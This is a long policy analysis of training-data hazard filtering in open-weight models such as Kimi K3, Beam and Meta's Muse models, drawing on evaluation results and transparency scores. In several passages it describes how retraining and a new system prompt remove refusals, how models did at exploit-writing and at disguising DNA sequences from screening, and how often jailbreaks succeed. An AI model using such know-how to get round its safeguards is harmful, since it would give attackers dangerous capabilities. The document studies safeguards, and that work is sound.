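Kimi K3 was better at hacking than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field, but well behind the leading American closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it on 23 July, a few days before the weights were due to be released. They had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

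In one test, the models had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,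 so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That would be alarming in a closed model, but for an open-weight model, the limit on what it can do matters more.

The assessment does not discuss where that limit came from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 failed on the hardest exploits because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The failure therefore may not mean that Moonshot filtered out hacking material. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploits. A model trained on it could match Claude at ordinary programming without learning to write serious exploits. In that case, Anthropic's classifiers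 would have unintentionally limited Kimi K3 as well, but this is only a hypothesis, and it assumes that Moonshot relied on Claude's answers.

Some evidence also points against a broad filter. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on contained technical tasks. The model solved several challenges in browser exploitation, memory corruption and certificate forgery, and was good at turning partial access into a complete attack. If Moonshot had removed most hacking text, the model would probably have done badly on these tasks too.

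Both sets of results are still consistent with either a narrow filter for advanced exploit writing or an ordinary weakness at long, difficult tasks. OpenAI gave the second explanation for most of gpt-oss's failures in simulated networks. Moonshot claimed to have removed cyberattack data for a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that is poor evidence about what it did for this model.

### What Reflection filtered for Beam

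Reflection describes its filter at two levels of detail. In the introduction to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it writes that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information). A reader of only this sentence could reasonably think that "harmful content" included material about weapons.

The safety chapter is more specific. In it, Reflection lists only duplicates, personal data and sexual content as filtered material, though it does not claim that the list is complete. But it says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which strongly implies that Beam's filter had no such component. Reflection deserves some credit for including this detail, which many developers omit.

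None of the filters that Reflection describes would remove a paper on how to grow a dangerous virus. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each document, and Beam trained on many of them more than once. Science and technical text made up about 24% of the training tokens, and Beam went through it 2.1 times on average.

Reflection also kept technical writing that other developers lose. Many developers clean web text with simple rules, about things like document length, that were designed for general prose. Reflection found that the usual version of these rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the text in its final web collections for science, mathematics and code. So it first sorted pages by subject with three small classifiers, then cleaned each subject with its own rules. This should make Beam better at science, but it probably also means that the training data still included some hazardous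 papers that a cruder pipeline would have dropped by accident.

Sorting documents by subject is a large part of hazard filtering. Reflection already had language models grade thousands of sample documents in each subject for quality, from 0 to 4, and could have had them grade for danger too. It could have taken categories from SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss, which has a taxonomy of biological topics for both data filtering and refusals. Reflection used a test based on that taxonomy.

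Computing time seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle to filtering. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. At the rate of the Deep Ignorance filtering run, checking all 13.7 trillion unique tokens would take about 72,000 chip-hours, a little over 2% of the pretraining total. The real share would probably be smaller, because Deep Ignorance used older, slower chips. The estimate leaves out both the time biologists would need to check the filter's decisions and any loss of useful science.

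### Biology scores for thirteen open models

Reflection tested Beam alongside twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b. Four of the tests measure knowledge. On three of them, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On the fourth, the advanced research test, other models grade its written answers.

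| Test | Subject | Human expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens that could serve as weapons | 31% | 61% | 60% |

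A filter for hazardous biology should lower the last two scores more than the first two. Beam shows the opposite pattern relative to Kimi K3. It scored about ten points lower on general biology, about the same on virology, and highest of all thirteen models on dangerous pathogens. This fits Reflection's statement that its filter did not target particular harms.

In the same comparison, Kimi K3's lead disappears on the dangerous subjects, but this is too little evidence to conclude that its training data was filtered. The last two tests have only about 100 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little, and a model can be relatively weak in virology for many reasons. Comparing hazardous subjects with neighbouring harmless ones is still a better check than looking at a single score, and anyone with the weights can do it.

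All thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test, so gpt-oss-120b beat the expert reference by at least 17 points despite OpenAI's CBRN filter. The filter may have lowered the score, but the model still had a lot of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens or could work it out.

The models differed much more in how often they refused. Reflection gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should decline for general users. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. As released, those ten models engaged with most of the requests, so an attacker would hardly need to strip out their refusals. However, wrong and incomplete answers also counted as failures to refuse, so these rates don't measure how much the models helped.

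Reflection ran these tests itself and had an interest in how its model compared with others. It used three of the competing models as the jury for some of the tests, but not the multiple-choice ones.

Reflection also tested whether models could complete technical tasks, which is different from knowing how to work with pathogens. In one test, the models had to divide ten DNA sequences into fragments that a laboratory could order and reassemble. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts and ranked eleventh. It also ranked eleventh, with an average score of 27.9%, at disguising sequences so that a DNA supplier's screening would miss them. But it scored 51.6% and came fifth when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted, which matters if an attacker can try again.

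### Marginal risk and the incentive to filter

In a trial, Reflection asked 20 people without a science education to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant.

The choice of control group matters more than the small sample. Meta's control teams for Llama 3 had only the internet, but Reflection's control group had another powerful model. Even a large trial of this kind could show only that Beam helps novices about as much as Kimi K3 does, and both might help them a great deal.

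Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under Reflection's framework, this rating means the model does not materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. The standard is reasonable for judging what one release changes, and OpenAI used a similar comparison for gpt-oss.

The availability of other strong open-weight models weakens the case for filtering any one of them. Removing knowledge of pathogens from Beam would protect few people while Kimi K3 is available, and developers of the other leading models can make the same argument. Filtering would protect more people if several leading developers adopted it at about the same time.

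### What silence can and cannot show

A developer's silence about filtering is weak evidence about the training data, but test scores can fill part of the gap. A high score on hazardous questions is good evidence that no filter removed the knowledge the test measures, whatever the developer did or wrote. Moonshot may have filtered some biology text from Kimi K3's training data without mentioning it, but the model still does nearly twice as well as the expert reference on dangerous pathogens. That score is more useful for judging how worrying the release is than a sentence in the model card would be.

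A low score is much weaker evidence, as the competing explanations for Kimi K3's hacking results show.

A developer may not know all the filtering applied to its model's training data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of which came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection. Motif 3's developers filtered parts of that collection further. A complete statement about filtering would have to cover the Nemotron data as well as the developers' own work.

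General disclosures about training data don't answer the question either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging pretraining disclosures, including whether developers give the amount of data in suitable units and whether they identify its main subject areas or sources in more detail than a broad claim such as "internet data". Reflection gives an exact amount for Beam and divides it into five categories, whereas Moonshot's card for Kimi K3 gives neither an amount nor a breakdown. But knowing that 24% of Beam's training data was scientific and technical doesn't tell a reader how much of it concerned dangerous pathogens.

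Supporters of open release often argue that openness improves safety. Reflection writes that researchers can inspect open models, stress-test them and find vulnerabilities. The more than 70 companies that signed the July 2026 letter made a similar point about defenders. The tests of Kimi K3 and Beam partly support this argument, since Irregular could run its own copy and Reflection could compare thirteen models under the same conditions. But none of these tests shows what a developer removed from its training data.

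The letter's argument is also a reason not to filter out hacking data, since a model that never learned how attackers exploit software would be less useful to the defenders the companies want to help. That reason is harder to apply to instructions for growing a pathogen, because most defenders don't need a general-purpose model to know them. Amodei replied that openness may make safeguards harder to develop, but this applies less to a data filter, which users can't switch off.

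Developers could remove much of the uncertainty, without revealing anything sensitive, by saying whether they filtered out material on weapons and hacking in a sentence as plain as Meta's statement about Llama 2. Even a "no" would be more informative than "refined data recipes" or a general reference to harmful content.

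## Transparency scores for open-weight developers' training data

Two research groups score AI developers on how much they disclose about training data. One publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares companies, and the other grades the training-data summaries that EU law requires. Neither scheme has a question about removing hazardous knowledge from training data, so a developer can earn a high score without mentioning a hazard filter.

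### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford University, with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and Berkeley, have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question about what the company has made public, and a satisfactory answer earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, including 20 on training data. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use.

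The team contacted 23 companies and scored each participant's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, answering every indicator. The team wrote reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings people checked. Two team members scored each answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores and disclose more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

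A company can earn a point without making the information public if it states that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. The team also generally gives the point when a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

| Developer | Model scored | Weights | Overall (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 12 | 5 |
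| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI and Mistral also release open-weight models, but the index scored their closed models, so the scores do not cover OpenAI's gpt-oss. Moonshot is not among the 13 companies scored. The index also excludes non-profits and universities, so it omits EleutherAI, the developer with the best-documented hazard filter.

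The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but only because of high scores from IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30, well below the overall mean of 41.

That mean rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. The fall partly reflects a harder test, in which 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some companies also disclosed less. Meta, whose score dropped from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training corpus in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell the most, from 55 to 18.

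Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, but the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% to 30%. Meta wrote a report. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not, which may explain part of their low scores.

### The indicators on training data

The 12 indicators on data acquisition cover disclosures such as the five largest public datasets, the name of the web crawler, and the sources of licensed and synthetic data. The five on data properties cover the amount of data, its languages and subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it.

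A hazard filter would belong under the three remaining indicators, on data processing. They cover the methods the developer used to turn acquired data into training data, the purpose of each method, and how the developer carried it out. None of the 20 definitions contains the word "filter" or mentions weapons, hacking or dangerous knowledge. A developer could address all three indicators by describing how it removed duplicates and spam. The scorers would have no way of knowing if it had also run a hazard filter and left it out.

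The index has five more indicators on safety mitigations, but four cover only post-training measures and the fifth covers theft of the weights. A developer therefore gets no credit on these indicators for filtering pretraining data.

Meta's result shows how a data score adds up. Llama 4 earned 4 of the 12 acquisition points, and 1 of the 5 for properties because Meta disclosed the amount of data. The published breakdown leaves out the small processing group, but Meta's points in the groups it does list already add up to 31, its overall score. Meta must therefore have earned none of the three processing points:

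4 (acquisition) + 0 (processing) + 1 (properties) = 5 out of 20

This fits Llama 4's model card, which lists no filters in its training-data section. IBM earned all 20 points and Mistral none.

### Grading the summaries that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. This rule has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

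The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* divides the form into 242 questions. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25, based on the information's importance. Questions that don't apply to a model don't count toward the total. The Lab then calculates one percentage for transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, meaning whether people can find and understand it. A score of 95% earns an A+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

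The evaluators assume that a developer's summary is correct unless it contradicts itself, so a developer could get full marks for describing a filter it never ran.

Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, scored 53.61% for transparency (C) and 48.64% for usefulness (D+), according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta did well on user data, with 86% for transparency and 100% for usefulness. It did badly on public datasets, with 32% for transparency, and worst on synthetic and other data, with 16% for transparency and 0% for usefulness.

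By December 2026 the Lab had found 80 summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives these results for some of the open-weight models:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
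| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | No summary found | No summary found |
| Granite 4.1 and 4.2 | IBM | No summary found | No summary found |

The fully open projects do best, as expected, because they already publish most of this information. IBM earned every point for data in the Stanford index for Granite 3.3, yet the Lab couldn't find summaries for its newer models. The Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some may exist but be hard to find. Moonshot and Alibaba do not appear among the summaries found or those missing.

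### What the official form asks about removed content

The form's one required field about removed content is "Removal of illegal content". In it, developers describe in general terms the measures they took to keep material that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the training data. A published paper on how to grow a dangerous virus is normally legal, so a developer can complete this field without mentioning a hazard filter.

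The answers are often vague even on illegal content. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may" use a measure to filter such content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

A developer could describe a hazard filter in an optional field for other information about data processing, but this would barely raise its grade from the Lab. The three questions about that field have a weight of 1 each, and one of them is whether the information is relevant to rights protected under EU law. Each of the four questions about the list of crawled websites has a weight of 25.

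Describing the filter under "Removal of illegal content" could even lower a developer's score. One question, with a weight of 15, is whether the developer kept to the subject and left out details about how it selected data for other reasons. This suits readers who want a short answer about illegal material, but it discourages detail that would help readers interested in the filtering of weapons-related data.

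Muse Spark's percentages, traced back to these questions, imply that Meta received half credit for describing measures against illegal content and half credit for keeping to the subject. The section's transparency score of 66% is possible only if the evaluators excluded the optional field from the total, so Meta probably left it blank.

The form's priorities follow from its legal purpose, which is mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, according to a passage of the AI Act quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm also reports a broader aim from the official notice on the form, which is to help researchers evaluate potential risks and harms from the way developers trained their models. A question about hazard filtering would serve that aim. Developers may also write more than the form requires, since the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template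 for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

### Why the scores don't measure filtering

Apertus has some of the best transparency scores of any model because its developers are open about their data sources. However, they mention no filter for weapons or hacking content in their account of the pretraining data.

Anthropic, by contrast, earned 3 of the 12 points for data acquisition and none of the 5 for data properties, but has published a matched comparison of models trained with and without a CBRN filter. The experiment doesn't prove that Anthropic filters Claude's data, but the low score isn't evidence against filtering either. Similarly, OpenAI said it had filtered gpt-oss for CBRN material, but the Lab found no summary for that model.

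Developers also have reasons unrelated to hazards for withholding details about their training data. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to name sources. Google told them that details about training data could help people poison it by planting harmful text for a model to learn from. A developer with these worries might withhold its list of sources whether or not it had filtered out virology.

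A high score can still help someone investigate a filtering claim. If a developer earns the Stanford points for third-party access and for data that outsiders could recreate, its claim is easier to test, though someone still has to test it.

A fair defense of both projects is that they set out to measure disclosure, not safety. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave its aim as encouraging developers to share more about how they build and deploy models. The AI Accountability Lab presents its grades as a measure of how well a summary meets the goals of the AI Act. On this view, a reader who treats an A as proof of safe training data has misread the grade.

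That defence is sound, but the choice of questions still affects what developers publish. For example, many American companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their model weights from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The 2025 index included an indicator on weight security, and eight of the 13 scored companies now disclose their measures. Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. They think this level of detail weakens security little, if at all. Anthropic and Google seem to agree, since both answered this question while citing security as a reason not to answer others.

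An indicator on hazard filtering could have a similar effect. The same question could go into the EU form, and the two would be easy to coordinate because Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the form's categories. The AI Accountability Lab already asks developers to state when a field doesn't apply, because readers can't tell what a blank means. If the field for hazard filtering were required, a developer that had done no filtering would have to write "none".

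## Meta's Muse models: from a closed release to open weights

In April 2026 Meta credited "pretraining data filtering" with helping its new model, Muse Spark, refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. This was new for Meta, which had listed no filters in the training-data section of Llama 4's model card. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private but later published those of two related models, Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October. By then Meta's own tests had shown that Muse Spark had enough knowledge to count as high risk despite the filter.

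### What Meta said about the filter

Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said at the time that the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons as "enabled by pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the same day, lists "filtering the data the model learns from" among the company's protections. Neither post explains what text Meta removed, how much or by what method.

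It is odd to credit a filter with refusals, because removing knowledge makes a model unable to answer, not unwilling. Meta may have removed hazardous science and found that this made refusal easier to teach, as Rathi and Radford found in small models trained without medical text. Or it may have filtered for behaviour, by removing examples of people complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues found that this kind of filtering does not build a lasting safeguard.

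Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, has a section on chemical and biological safeguards. It covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, measures against repeat offenders and long-term monitoring of users. It does not mention the data filter, although Meta says it left some safeguards out to avoid weakening them. The EU summary that the AI Accountability Lab graded is unlikely to describe the filter either, since Meta probably left the relevant field blank.

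### High risk before safeguards

Meta rates a model "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills succeeds at complex biological or chemical work. Meta could not rule this out for Muse Spark without safeguards.

Part of the evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the firm Faculty and outside experts. Each task represents a bottleneck that would normally stop an attacker. Meta called a model's answers at least "possibly enabling" if they earned half the points on an expert's marking scheme. Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational ones, such as planning. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison, which Meta did not name, reached it on 8, 9 and 12 tasks respectively.

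The models had no web access or other tools, so Meta regards the results as a lower bound. But the marking is uncertain, because experts disagreed about what score would show that a model could help a real attacker, and because Meta used the unnamed open-weight model to grade every answer, including that model's own.

"Before safeguards" almost certainly means before every safeguard except the pretraining filter. Meta can switch off a guardrail for a test, but removing the filter would require training another model. Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark for the 44 tasks, which had skipped alignment training but presumably came from the same pretraining. The high-risk rating therefore seems to apply to a model trained on filtered data.

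The difference between refusing a question and not knowing the answer is especially clear in results from SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse 87 of the test's 100 questions. When Meta asked for written answers to those 87, the finished Meta AI product refused 94.3% of them. On the multiple-choice version, Muse Spark without the product's guardrails scored 55.7%, well above the expert reference of 31%.

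### Whether the scores show a filter

Meta's documents give the following results, which come from separate rounds of testing.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.2% | 54.4% | 53.2% | 41.5% | 58.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 26.1% | 49.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 44.9% | 55.7% | 61.9% | 52.3% | 59.6% |
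| WMDP-Bio | 85.9% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 86.5% | 89.1% |

In April, Muse Spark showed a hint of weakness on pathogens, as one would expect if dangerous biology had been filtered out of its training data. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on molecular biology but scored 7 to 9 points below them on pathogens. However, it did slightly better than both on virology, and the pathogen gap could be chance, since it was measured on 100 questions.

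Most of the gap had closed by July. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the updated model gained about 6 points on pathogens and came within a point of Gemini, while its molecular biology score fell slightly. If a filter caused the earlier weakness, Meta's later training may have restored some of the missing knowledge.

Version 1.1 remained high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity. The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%. The model was still poor at complete attacks, succeeding in 0.5% of attempts on a test of realistic scenarios, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. In its filtering claim, Meta gives biological and chemical weapons as examples but doesn't mention hacking.

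### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has about 30 billion parameters, and a compressed version fits on a single consumer graphics card. Meta made the model by distillation, training it on Muse Spark's output.

According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the training data came from public sources, third parties and Meta's own products, and was "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". "Curated" could include hazard filtering, but the card's entry on training data doesn't mention any. NVIDIA's card for the model, *Muse Glimmer* (2026), lists the amount of training data and how Meta collected it as "Undisclosed". Muse Spark's filter would not automatically protect Glimmer, because Glimmer could learn hazardous material from any unfiltered text in its own training data.

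Meta justifies the release by saying that Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and so falls outside its definition of "Frontier AI". Meta still tested the model's scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and rated its risk in chemistry and biology "moderate or lower". It inferred the same rating for cybersecurity from the first Muse Spark's results, without a separate assessment.

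The scores partly support this. Glimmer scores about 13 points lower than Muse Spark on both molecular biology and virology, but only 3.4 points lower on pathogens, even though Meta considered Muse Spark high risk. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model of similar size, beats Glimmer by 9 points on molecular biology and by less than 2 on pathogens. A hazard filter should produce the opposite pattern, with the larger gap on pathogens.

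A better argument for Meta is that Gemma outscored Glimmer on all three of SecureBio's tests, so Glimmer probably added little to what people could already download. As released, Glimmer also refused more high-risk biology requests than any of the other twelve models in Reflection's comparison. However, a user can train those refusals away, and we found no test of Glimmer after adversarial fine-tuning.

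### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active per token, and Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the model derives from Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's controls.

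TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reports that Meta stressed it had built strong safety measures into the model, but gives no details. No statement about data filtering was found in these accounts of the release.

Wang said Meta usually does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta had announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, days earlier. Wang's reasons explain why Wonder is closed, but building a stronger model did not make Muse Spark Open safer.

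Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a broader argument in an August essay, calling "balance of power" the "foundation of safety" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). On this view, spreading capable AI widely is itself a protection. That might justify accepting some risk from open weights, but it isn't evidence of how large that risk is.

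The six questions give these results for the three models:

| Question | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hazard? | Biological and chemical weapons, as examples of what the model refuses | No filter mentioned in the training-data entry | No statement found |
| Which training stages? | Pretraining | No statement found | No statement found |
| What method? | Not explained in either launch post | No statement found | No statement found |
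| How much did Meta remove? | Not given in either launch post | No statement found | No statement found |
| What effect did anyone measure? | High risk before other safeguards; no matched comparison found | Knowledge tests; no matched comparison found | No statement found |
| Can outsiders check? | No, the weights are closed | They can test the weights | They can test the weights |

### What protects the open version

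Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its April assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights. It also promised additional reports if it released the model in a substantially different setting or in versions with different risks. Publishing a successor's weights seems to meet those conditions, and Meta had said its standards apply to both open and closed releases. We found no evaluation report for Muse Spark Open and no explanation from Meta of what limits the model once someone removes its safety training.

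Monitoring and account bans helped bring Muse Spark down to "moderate or lower", but Meta can't apply them when people run the weights on their own computers. The extra safety training stays in the model, and Meta has improved it. A set of jailbreak attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against the first Muse Spark and 0.5% against version 1.1. But these attacks use only prompts. People who have the weights can also retrain the model, and a little retraining removed most refusals from the Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested.

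Muse Spark Open is twice the size of the largest of those Llama models, so retraining it would cost more. That is a modest obstacle, because one capable person can retrain it and share the result. The software company Mixpeek says users must also pass an access check on Hugging Face and accept Meta's licence. Neither step stops someone from passing on a copy. The model can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, so using a copy wouldn't require a data centre.

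In Meta's own tests, the helpful-only version of Muse Spark still declined some of the 44 tasks because of leftover safety data that Meta could not fully remove. Rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, reduced the refusals enough for testing without visibly worsening the answers. People who run open weights can also write their own system prompt. The released version has more safety training and might resist this, but Meta's experience suggests that combining retraining with a new system prompt may remove refusals that retraining alone does not.

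If refusals are removed, the remaining protection would be the model's lack of hazardous knowledge. Meta could have strengthened that protection by retraining Muse Spark Open on more strictly filtered data or by trying to remove hazardous knowledge after training. The reports of the release mention only additional safety training. If Muse Spark Open has the same pretraining as the closed models, it probably also has the knowledge that led Meta to rate them high risk.

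Meta could still defend the release by arguing that comparable open-weight models were already available. One had nearly matched Muse Spark on the 44 tasks in April, and Kimi K3, which has similar biology scores, has been available since the summer. An attacker who removed Muse Spark Open's refusals might therefore gain little. OpenAI and Reflection made similar arguments for their own releases. But Meta would have to change its standard to make this argument, because its high-risk threshold depends on whether a model could substantially contribute to an attack, and it said it focused mostly on absolute performance for the bottleneck tasks.

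The original rating may also have been too cautious. "Cannot rule out" requires little evidence, and Meta had little reason to dispute the result while it could add safeguards to a closed service. A later study might have found that the models help attackers less than Meta feared. Meta would need to publish that study so that others could judge it, especially since its own consultants had agreed that Muse Spark could lower barriers for attackers.

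Meta already has most of what it needs for a better test. It makes helpful-only versions of its models, so it could run a helpful-only Muse Spark Open on the same 44 tasks, this time with web access. The result would approximate what an attacker gets by removing the refusals. Meta could then train that version on the text its filter had removed, if it kept a copy, and see how much the scores rise.

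## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing data about cyberattacks

On 24 October 2026, nine days after Meta released Muse Spark Open, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight upgrade of Kimi K3. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Unlike Meta, Moonshot published a measurement of the effect of removing data. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures.

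Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November and put them on Hugging Face that day, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Metro Libre describes two conditions, both commercial, that apply only to large businesses.

### What Moonshot removed, and from which stages

More detailed accounts of Moonshot's post suggest that "training corpus" refers to mid-training data, though the phrase sounds like pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up its later training. The company traced this to security content scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both for the open release. Maier wrote his article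 with help from AI, but The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* names the same two stages.

Pretraining was already over. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, adding reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and replacing some of K3's attention layers with a kind that needs less compute, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. So whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was probably still in the weights when the removal began.

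A reinforcement-learning environment is a place where a model can practise. For ordinary coding, it might be an isolated machine holding a program with a bug. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code, and an automatic check rewards it if the program passes its tests. A security environment works the same way, but the model might be rewarded for breaking into the program. Developers use these environments on a large scale. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated machines while training and testing K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

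Unlike deleting a document, removing an environment therefore takes away practice at a skill rather than facts the model could have memorised. Deep Ignorance filtered only text.

These accounts don't mention filtering biology or chemistry data. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on BioMysteryBench, a biology test, within 1.5 points of the best closed models in IT之家's table. That score makes a broad removal of biology data unlikely, but it is little evidence for or against a narrow filter for weapons data. The accounts also don't say how much cyber data Moonshot removed or how it identified that data.

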